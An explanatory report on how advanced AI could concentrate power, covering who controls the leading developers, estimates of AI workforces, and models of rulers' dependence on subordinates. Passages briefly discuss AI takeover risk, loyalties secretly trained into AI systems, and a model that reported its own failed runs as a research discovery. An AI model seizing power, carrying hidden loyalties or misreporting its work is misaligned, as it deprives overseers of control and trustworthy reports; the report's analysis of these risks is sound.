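# How AGI Could Concentrate Power in a Few Hands

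## What concentrated power means and who controls advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human work at least as well as a skilled person. Several companies say they aim to build it. One risk researchers associate with AGI is that the few people who direct it could gain more control over economies, governments or armies than any ruler or company has had before, because they would no longer need large numbers of other people to work, administer and fight for them. This danger comes from AI that does what its owners tell it to do, unlike the better-known worry that AI systems will escape human control.

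A person can worry about centralized control of AI without worrying about an AI takeover. Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown, but he regards "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger because people will get most of what they read and hear through AI (quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026).

### Power as a matter of degree

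Power here means the ability to get things done and to decide for others. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes it as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. This definition draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their own will despite resistance. Because power is a probability, it comes in degrees. A president might be almost certain to succeed in repairing a bridge, likely to succeed in passing a budget, and very unlikely to succeed in cancelling an election. Anything that improves the odds of cancelling the election adds to the president's power, even if no law changes.

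Power is also relative. A company that doubles its workforce gains little on rivals who double theirs. The important measure is the power differential, the gap between what one actor can get done and what others can, including what they can do to stop that actor.

Power is already very unequal, but the inequality has limits. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections and more than 800 million live on less than $3 a day. The three richest men together own around $1 trillion. But more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country accounts for more than about a quarter of world output, and no company has revenue equal to even 1% of it. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in the equivalent of about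 0.6%, and this overstates its share because revenue includes the cost of the goods it buys from others.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best human experts in nearly every field. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, explicitly include economic and military abilities, which bear most directly on power. They expect superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, citing the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one.

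An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. It might search a company's files, write a program, run it and correct the errors. Many copies of one model can work as agents at the same time, and the number depends on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Compute comes from specialised chips in data centres. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but chips and data centres are expensive and scarce, so their owners can ration the work that AI does.

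Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intended. An aligned system can still do harm if its makers have harmful aims. Most arguments about concentrated power assume that researchers have solved or nearly solved alignment, since a would-be ruler needs AI that obeys. A system's controller is the person or small group whose instructions it actually follows. This is usually the owner or someone the owner has authorised, but someone who steals the model or an engineer who tampers with its training could become the controller without any legal right to it.

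### How much concentration counts as extreme

The 80,000 Hours profile describes a world in which a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future. A general who used AI to seize one country would not meet this standard, because no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today. The profile treats such a seizure as a possible step on the way. The standard covers kind rulers as well as cruel ones, and it can apply even where every formal institution survives. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a United States that still holds elections, with voters content because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. The definition is vague because it doesn't specify how small the group must be or which decisions count as important.

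*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a more recent, numerical definition, fewer than 25 people controlling the future, and estimates the chance of that outcome. It is a pseudonymous post from the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation where Hadshar works. A fixed number ensures that forecasters are estimating the same event, but the cutoff is arbitrary. A ruling committee of 24 would count and one of 30 would not, though the difference would hardly matter to everyone else. The estimate also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend, so it leaves out cases in which weaker AI is enough to keep a dictator in place.

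Stead and Hobbs set three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. An actor can be a whole country or company. Even a democracy could qualify if its economy outgrew the rest of the world's and its government dictated terms to everyone else, though far more than 25 people would share in its decisions. A dictator whom the public overthrew after ten years would not qualify, however brutal the dictatorship. A group that held overwhelming power but left other people's say intact would not qualify either, though 80,000 Hours would also worry about that group.

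Requiring entrenchment makes the framework less useful for recognising a scenario in progress than for sorting scenarios in advance, because nobody living under a new regime can know whether it will prove irreversible. Hadshar commented on drafts of Stead and Hobbs's framework, and 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people who work on the problem, so agreement among the definitions is weak evidence that they mark a natural boundary. Most of the concrete dangers in this literature, such as a coup in a single country, meet none of the three definitions and matter partly because they could lead to outcomes that do.

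### People, AI systems and drifting institutions

This report covers the case where people use obedient AI to gain power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) names three conditions that make this more likely: an AI workforce loyal to the heads of an institution, loyalties secretly trained into AI systems, and powerful capabilities that only a few people can use.

AI systems might instead seize power for themselves, in which case the people who controlled them would lose power along with everyone else. Bensinger and colleagues expect superintelligent AI to pursue the wrong goals and probably cause human extinction. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

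Power could also become concentrated without anyone seeking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. Once machines do the work better and more cheaply, managers and officials face pressure to remove people from it, and those who resist lose out to those who do not. Each decision can look sensible to the person who makes it, but together these decisions leave people with little influence over the systems they live in.

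These outcomes differ in whether a few people, an AI system, or nobody in particular ends up making the decisions. Their early stages could look much the same, with AI taking over work in companies and ministries while fewer and fewer people understand what it does. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI automates its own research in 2029, and the US government places all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 those systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and filter what members read, always with a slight tilt towards Apex. A council member who noticed the tilt would find it very hard to tell whether Apex's executives had trained it in, the AI had developed aims of its own, or nobody had thought carefully about the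 training.

Takeovers in which both people and AI systems seek power are also likely. Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile* reports a complaint that most takeovers would be of this kind, making it hard to tell at the time whether people or AI were taking over. An executive who acts on AI advice that no human can check may believe he is in charge long after he has stopped making the decisions. The distinction still matters for choosing remedies. Auditing AI for hidden objectives helps against both human plotters and disobedient AI, but making AI more obedient reduces the chance that it rebels while giving human plotters a better tool.

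### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied two of the field's older terms. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), he used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a democratic world government, a dictator or an AI, and the term applies whether or not it would rule well. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he added "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. With these terms, one can ask whether the first project to build superintelligence would gain such a lead and use it to set up a singleton.

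OpenAI's founders, who started it as a nonprofit in 2015, argued in private about who should control AGI. In September 2017, while they were negotiating control of a planned for-profit arm, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and Sam Altman that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an AGI dictatorship. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of the rival laboratory DeepMind might create one. Sutskever replied, in effect, that OpenAI should then avoid a structure that could let Musk become the dictator. The correspondence became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

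Academic work was more tentative. Clarke and Whittlestone's *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) said AI would probably shift the balance of power but left open whether society would become more or less equal. The detailed studies of coups and of gradual disempowerment date from 2025. In September 2026, Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* launched the blog of a new team at OpenAI, which starts from the view that concentration of power is the largest category of AI risk in the long run.

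### Who controls the leading developers

Sutskever worried about corporate structure, which has changed a good deal in the past fourteen months. The leading developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Whoever runs these companies also directs models that the public has not seen.

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Its shares began trading in November. The seven co-founders belong to Founder LLC, which owns a single special share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. If a simple majority decides, four founders can outvote all other shareholders combined. The public's shares carry the remaining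 49.9%, and the founders own some of those too.

However, shareholders do not choose most of Anthropic's board. A Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The founders' votes decide the other three board seats. Since boards ordinarily hire and dismiss chief executives, the trust's four directors could in principle remove Dario Amodei, who runs the company. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On that reading, the trust is a much weaker check on founders who have the staff's support than on a founder who has lost it.

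The arrangement can also expire. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. Much would then depend on the trustees. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing them is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped choose the initial ones. Frazier also found no explicit rule in the prospectus that gives the board the final decision on releasing a dangerous model.

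OpenAI has a different design, which separates ownership from control. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public mission alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept 26% of the shares, slightly less than the 27% that Microsoft held in February 2026. Under a signed memorandum of understanding, the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of stock. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% and still control the board. Ebrahim (2026) concluded that the nonprofit had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, but that conclusion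 treats ownership and control as the same thing.

The Foundation therefore has strong legal control, but its independence is more doubtful. When the restructuring took effect, the boards of the Foundation and the company were virtually identical, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman, the chief executive. The boards have since separated somewhat. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano joined that board in September 2026 as a non-voting observer at the company. The safety committee can halt a release even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds, but ordinarily Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

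When OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in 2023, it had the legal authority throughout but lacked the support of the people whose work made the company valuable. The directors fired him on November 17, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety.

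Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses an older method of keeping control. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have for years held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, and Mark Zuckerberg has a similar majority at Meta. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, places Anthropic in the same tradition. A founder with a majority of the votes can replace a board that tries to dismiss him, a legal power Altman did not have in 2023.

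Developers also depend on the companies that supply their compute. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Any of these suppliers could slow a developer down, but could not easily direct what the developer's models do.

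### What governments can compel

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had authority over OpenAI's charitable assets and used its restructuring to extract binding commitments. One of these bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. Enforcement depends on what outsiders can see, and in September 2026 the advocates at Not For Private Gain (2026) were still waiting for OpenAI's first report under the agreements.

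The US federal government has asked for less. TVW describes a voluntary partnership in which developers let intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release, though no general mandate requires them to. The government's stronger tools include the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president order companies to put government contracts first. It is open to dispute how far that power extends to making a company train an AI model or hand one over.

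The government can also punish a developer that refuses its terms. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) recounts that a court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot. It is evidence that a government can punish a developer severely, though that is less power than control over the developer's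 models.

Chinese developers have less legal room to refuse their government, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. 80,000 Hours expects governments to seek more control over AI as it becomes more capable, possibly by merging a country's AI development into a single project. Such a merger would put the powers now divided among founders, trustees, directors and officials under one chain of command.

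## How one person could command the work of millions

The size of a workforce of AI workers under one person's command would depend on hardware rather than recruitment. Hiring a million people takes years, and each of them needs training, pay and a manager. A company whose AI model can do their jobs needs only spare chips to start another copy, which begins with everything the first one learned.

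### Copies, hours, speed and skill

Davidson and colleagues multiply four factors in their estimate: the number of copies, the hours each copy works, how fast it thinks and how skilled it is.

A year has 8,760 hours and the average American worker works about 1,800 of them, so an AI copy that never stops works nearly as many hours as five people. If it also thinks ten times as fast as a person, it does 30 eight-hour days of thinking in one day, and at a hundred times human speed it does 300. On skill, Davidson and colleagues cite research by O'Boyle and Aguinis, who found that workers three standard deviations above the median produce about 25 times as much as the median worker. An employer can hire only a few such people, but a developer can run as many copies of its best model as its hardware allows.

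Copies and speed compete for the same compute. Hardware that runs 100 million copies at human speed could instead run one million at a hundred times human speed, for the same total thinking. In practice, the faster copies do less work in total. Anthropic sells its Claude Fable 5.2 model at 2.5 times the normal speed for double the price, according to thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. If the price reflects the compute, the same hardware runs only a fifth as many fast copies as normal ones, and together they do half the work. A controller might accept that in a crisis, or for a problem in which each step depends on the last, but many slow copies are better for reading a million case files.

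### How large the workforce could be

Davidson and colleagues start from a forecast by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing. Epoch expects the largest AI company of 2030 to have computing power equivalent to 100 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI compute. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Epoch assumes that a company gets 40% of this in practice.

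10⁸ chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³ operations per second

The next step is to divide by what one human-equivalent mind needs. Nobody knows that number, so the calculation borrows Joseph Carlsmith's estimates of the computation in a human brain, which run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The middle of that range gives

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100 million copies

100 million × 8,760 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 490 million full-time workers

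For comparison, the United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, according to *Counting AGIs*, and Davidson and colleagues put the world's research and development workforce at around 20 million. The answer depends heavily on the brain estimate.

| Operations per second for one mind | Copies | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | about 50 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | about 490 million |
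| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | about 5 million |

Davidson and colleagues think the larger workforces are more plausible, because recent progress suggests that AI can match people using relatively little computation and because researchers keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. All three rows assume that AI in 2030 will be able to do what a person can do using as much computation as a human brain, which no one has confirmed.

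The number of workers can also be estimated from the text that models produce, rather than by comparison with the brain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in October 2025 that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one). A person who thinks at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5 would match 80 million people if its tokens were worth as much as theirs. Its tokens were probably worth less, because GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million of them on software tasks that take a person one hour. That lowers the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million, and counted only tasks that GPT-5 could do at all. The brain method gives about 100,000 workers for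 the same hardware. The two estimates differ seventyfold even for hardware that already exists, which is a good reason to treat any figure for 2030 as a rough order of magnitude.

The hardware forecast was bold, but data from 2026 suggest it is still achievable. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the world had the equivalent of just over 15 million H100s in January. In the calculation, a single company has more than six times that many. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reports that there were about 20 million AI chips by August and that the number was doubling roughly every nine months, which would lead to about 200 million by the end of 2028. Two more years at that pace would bring the total to well over a billion, and the company would need less than a tenth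 of them.

OpenAI's plans fall somewhat short of the equivalent of 100 million H100s. The company intends to have 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, up from 1.9 in 2025, according to a memo Tangermann describes in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. Its hardware in late 2025 equalled about 1.1 million H100s. Sixteen times the power would bring that to around 17 million, so OpenAI would also need about six times as much computing from each watt to reach 100 million. Tangermann adds that about half the data centres due to open in the United States face delay or cancellation.

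However, counting operations understates how many agents the newer chips can run, because agents working on long tasks need a lot of fast memory. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw operations per second grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI expects slower growth from here. According to the same article, one of the newest chips achieved only about half its calculated capacity in a test on a real model.

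Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that hardware made from 2025 through 2027 could run enough agents on the best current models to match the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With cheaper models, the number rises to about 8 billion. They base these estimates on forecast shipments of high-bandwidth memory, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. The totals cover the whole world and don't account for the quality of the work.

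A controller also could not use all of a company's hardware without cutting off its customers. In 2025 about 44% of OpenAI's compute ran models, mostly for users, and the rest went to training and experiments. Taking 44% off the 490 million workers leaves about 270 million. For a nearer date, suppose one company has a quarter of the hardware that Li and Bye count, roughly what each of the three largest cloud companies might hold. After the same deduction, it could run between 20 million and 100 million workers if it stopped training new models. The chief executive of OpenAI or Anthropic would face a further obstacle, because cloud partners own virtually all the compute these companies use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Those partners might notice if the company stopped serving customers.

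### What agents get done today

Each OpenAI researcher in October ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). An hour of an agent's time is still worth less than an hour of a good employee's. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

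Those figures come from OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026), which also estimates how often the agents succeed. Without help, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of assignments to write the code that serves models to users.

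The company also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If the remaining 60% with agents are worth as much as the full team without them, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7, far less than 5.7 extra colleagues would. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024, which suggests a somewhat larger gain. Both polls were about hypothetical choices rather than measured output.

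Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and graded them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work. A score of 65% does not save 65% of the labour, because someone still has to find and fix each mistake. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave an experiment such a small token budget that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a round with newer models, in which again none of the six met the employee standard.

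AI models look more capable on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 paid projects that took people 29 hours on average. The best model now produces acceptable work on 41.3% of the projects, up from 2.5% in October 2025, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The index excludes manual work, conversations with clients and assignments that last for months.

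In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that such tests overstate AI's abilities. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents at work reliably finish much shorter tasks than benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. The freelance results weaken his argument a little, since many of those jobs took days. But each came with a written brief and the necessary files, and a large part of an employee's job is working out what the brief should say.

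### What slows the work down

Extra agents help most when a job splits into independent pieces. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but, after a point, adds very little to the ability to solve harder ones. But this claim rests on a few small experiments, and many observers credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Mathematics may suit swarms better than most work does, because a proof is either valid or not.

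Extra labour can go to waste when success is harder to recognise. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents spent less than half their budget for using AI models. They gave up their most ambitious ideas within a day, so another million copies with the same judgement would probably have done the same.

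Even perfect agents would have to wait for some things. Suppose AI cannot speed up a share s of a job at all, and does the rest k times as fast. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

If a fraction s of a job cannot be sped up, the whole job can never go more than 1/s times as fast, however fast the rest is done. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If 5% of a job cannot be sped up, the limit is 20 times as fast. Doing the other 95% ten times as fast makes the whole job 6.9 times as fast, and doing it a thousand times as fast makes the whole job only 19.6 times as fast.

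The share s differs greatly between fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and other subjects where researchers can make progress through reasoning or simulation, and smaller ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. After a new weapon is designed, a factory still has to build it. Agents also need data, and they can't use reasoning to recover a fact that nobody recorded. Some delays are institutional. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a US advisory committee met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings 15 days ahead. A government that ignored its own rules could shorten such delays, but not the trial itself.

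Amdahl's law limits how fast one job finishes, but a controller with enough agents could still start a thousand slow projects at once, unless they needed the same laboratory, factory or person. They would all need the controller, who has to explain each task and check the result. If a task worth a day of human work takes 24 minutes to explain and check, one person can direct 20 such tasks in an eight-hour day, whether 20 agents are available or 20 million. To direct a million tasks a day, the person could spend only about 0.03 seconds on each.

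One person can therefore command the work of millions only if AI systems also do the managing, by dividing up the work, instructing other agents and checking the results. OpenAI's researchers cannot yet leave all of this to AI. In its September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), the company found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. A separate problem is whether a controller could trust AI managers to pass on orders faithfully.

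Robots would ease the physical bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots that could handle samples, build laboratories and staff assembly lines would let a controller run many more experiments and factories in parallel. General-purpose models are getting better at controlling robots. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 outperformed most AI systems built specifically for robots on a test with a simulated two-armed machine. But existing factories would have to build the first generations of robots, and robots would not make cell cultures grow faster or change the controller's 24 minutes.

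### Who already has this reach

One person using AI can already get through more of some kinds of work than anyone could alone. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking the model to start a business that would take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, settled on a newsletter for equipment salespeople, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issue. In searching, summarising, monitoring and routine programming too, how much a person can get done depends largely on how much AI they can afford. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a debugging job costing $50 to $100 in a programmer's time would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. Few people could afford to work like OpenAI's heaviest users, however, at $23,000 a day, or nearly $6 million over a working year.

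The head of a frontier developer can command far more of this kind of work than any customer. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million digital workers, now over a year old, was more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. For reading, sorting and other tasks that agents do well, "orders of magnitude more than any single human" is already an understatement. That description does not fit whole jobs that depend on judgement, where the best evidence from OpenAI suggests that each researcher's output has roughly doubled. Physical work has hardly changed. The executive still needs hundreds of skilled people to choose the problems and catch the agents' mistakes, and these people can resign or refuse.

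## Why leaders depend on subordinates and how AI changes this

Skilled employees who can resign from a frontier developer limit what its chief executive can do, and nearly every leader faces a similar limit. Leaders need people to draft decrees, move money and guard palaces, and each of these people can do the job badly, slowly or not at all. The philosopher David Hume thought this was true even of absolute rulers. He wrote that a sultan could drive his ordinary subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik, 2012) begins with that remark.

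### What gets lost between an order and its result

Delegation loss is the gap between what a leader orders and what subordinates do, whether through error, delay, self-interest or refusal. Suppose a president orders a new permit system, and the order passes through a minister, an agency head, a regional director, an office manager and a clerk. If each of these five levels carries out 90% of the intent it receives, the share that survives is

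0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

or 59%. At 95% per level the president gets 77%, and at 80% only 33%. The calculation assumes that nobody further down repairs a mistake made higher up. Good clerks sometimes do, so it is a guide to how losses compound rather than a measurement of any real ministry.

Training and clearer instructions can reduce honest mistakes. Self-interest is harder to remove, because subordinates gain from it. Dragu and Przeworski, in *Preventive Repression* (2018), study the security agencies that stop a ruler's opponents from organising. They distinguish "politics", in which agents use their influence to take a larger share of the benefits of rule from the ruler, from "corruption", in which agents enrich themselves on the side. The ruler has trouble catching either, because he hired the agents to watch people he could not watch himself.

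AI could shorten the chain. If it did the work of three of the five levels perfectly, 81% of the president's intent would survive the two remaining human levels. But losses between AI systems also compound, so a chain of five AI levels would need to preserve about 98% at each level to deliver 90% at the end. Replacing officials with AI might also remove a safeguard, because officials who delay carrying out a foolish order sometimes save the leader who gave it.

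### The supporters a ruler has to keep

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, sets out a general theory of whom rulers must please. The winning coalition is the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. Its members come from the selectorate, which is everyone who could in principle belong to the coalition. In a democracy the coalition may be close to half the voters, while in a military dictatorship it may be a few hundred officers and officials.

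A dictator who has $100 million a year to spend on staying in power and needs 1,000 supporters can pay each of them $100,000. If he needed a million supporters, he could pay each only $100, and he would do better to spend the money on roads or hospitals that they could all use. This is how the theory explains why rulers who depend on many people tend to provide more for the public.

Supporters are also more loyal when many other people could replace them. Suppose 100,000 people are eligible for the dictator's 1,000 places. A supporter who helps a challenger take over may lose his place, because the new ruler may prefer other people. If the new ruler chose at random, the supporter would have a 1 in 100 chance of keeping his place, so he would be giving up $100,000 a year for an expected value of about $1,000 a year.

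Now suppose AI does the work of 900 supporters. The dictator can pay the remaining 100 up to $1 million a year each. A successor would also need only 100 people, so a defector's chance of being one of them would fall to 1 in 1,000, and that chance would still be worth about $1,000 a year on average. Each remaining supporter would therefore have ten times as much to lose by defecting. A dictator who needed no supporters could keep the whole $100 million, though he would still depend on citizens for work and taxes unless AI replaced those too.

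This arithmetic treats supporters as interchangeable, which is truer of minor officials than of the people who keep an AI system running. If only ten engineers knew how to restart a national data centre, they could demand a great deal, and a new ruler would need the same ten. During the transition to an automated state, the coalition could therefore shrink while its members became harder to replace. They would lose that bargaining power once AI could do their jobs.

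### Loyal subordinates or competent ones

Rulers also have to decide how able their closest subordinates should be. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2011) models a ruler who relies on a vizier, or chief minister, for protection against his enemies. A competent vizier is better at judging how strong an enemy is, which makes him more useful to the ruler but also better able to tell when he would gain from betrayal.

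A small example shows the problem. Half of all plots would succeed if the vizier joined them. Joining a successful plot is worth $10 million to him, and joining a failed one costs him the equivalent of $20 million. A vizier who cannot tell which plots will succeed expects to lose $5 million by joining one, so he stays loyal. A vizier who judges correctly 80% of the time can wait for a plot that looks promising, and then he expects to gain

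0.8 × $10 million − 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million

The ruler can offer him more than that to stay, or hire someone less perceptive. With these payoffs, any vizier who is right more than two-thirds of the time is a danger to the ruler.

The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits Egorov and Sonin with the first model of this trade-off. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin calls it a toy model that gives a rough idea of how things work but is little use for precise forecasts.

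McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, doubt that rulers gain by choosing incompetent commanders. Soldiers and weapons cost money, but competence is free in their model, so a ruler should appoint the able general and give him a smaller army. They cite the treatment of Saddam Hussein's senior officers after the Iran–Iraq War as evidence. Their objection is strongest for generals, whose power a ruler can limit through the budget, and weaker for spy chiefs and close advisers, whose power comes mainly from what they know.

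A ruler with an obedient AI adviser would not have to choose between loyalty and competence. The system could be better than any vizier at judging plots without joining one. Insecure dictators would gain the most, since Egorov and Sonin expect them to sacrifice the most competence for loyalty. Their opponents would lose the protection of being hunted by people who are often not very good at it.

### Guards strong enough to depose the ruler

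An army that can protect a ruler can usually also remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite figures showing that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and almost half involved the military. Soldiers can also bring down a ruler without attacking him, as when Egypt's army abandoned Hosni Mubarak in 2011 when crowds demanded that he go.

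In *Contracting on Violence*, Svolik (2013) argues that repression can make a dictator dependent on his army. A dictator has to deter the people he excludes from power. If they form a large, organised and potentially violent opposition, only the army can defeat them, and it can use his dependence to make demands. Svolik predicts that armies are most likely to intervene in politics when the threat from the masses is moderate, and his data on military interventions support this.

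McMahon and Slantchev reduce the dilemma to a short calculation. A general whose competence is θ (theta) and whose army has resources m defeats an opponent with this probability:

θm ÷ (θm + opponent's resources)

A loyal general keeps his present position if the army defeats the outside threat. A general who rebels must win the coup and then defeat the same threat to become ruler. The table shows three cases in which the general's competence is 1, the ruler's own guard has a strength of 1, the general's present position is worth half as much to him as ruling, and a coup reduces his payoff by 0.1.

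| Army | Outside threat | Chance that a coup succeeds | Chance of defeating the threat | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | General's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 67% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.43 | Coup |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.07 | Loyalty |
| 2 | 6 | 67% | 25% | 0.13 | 0.07 | Loyalty |

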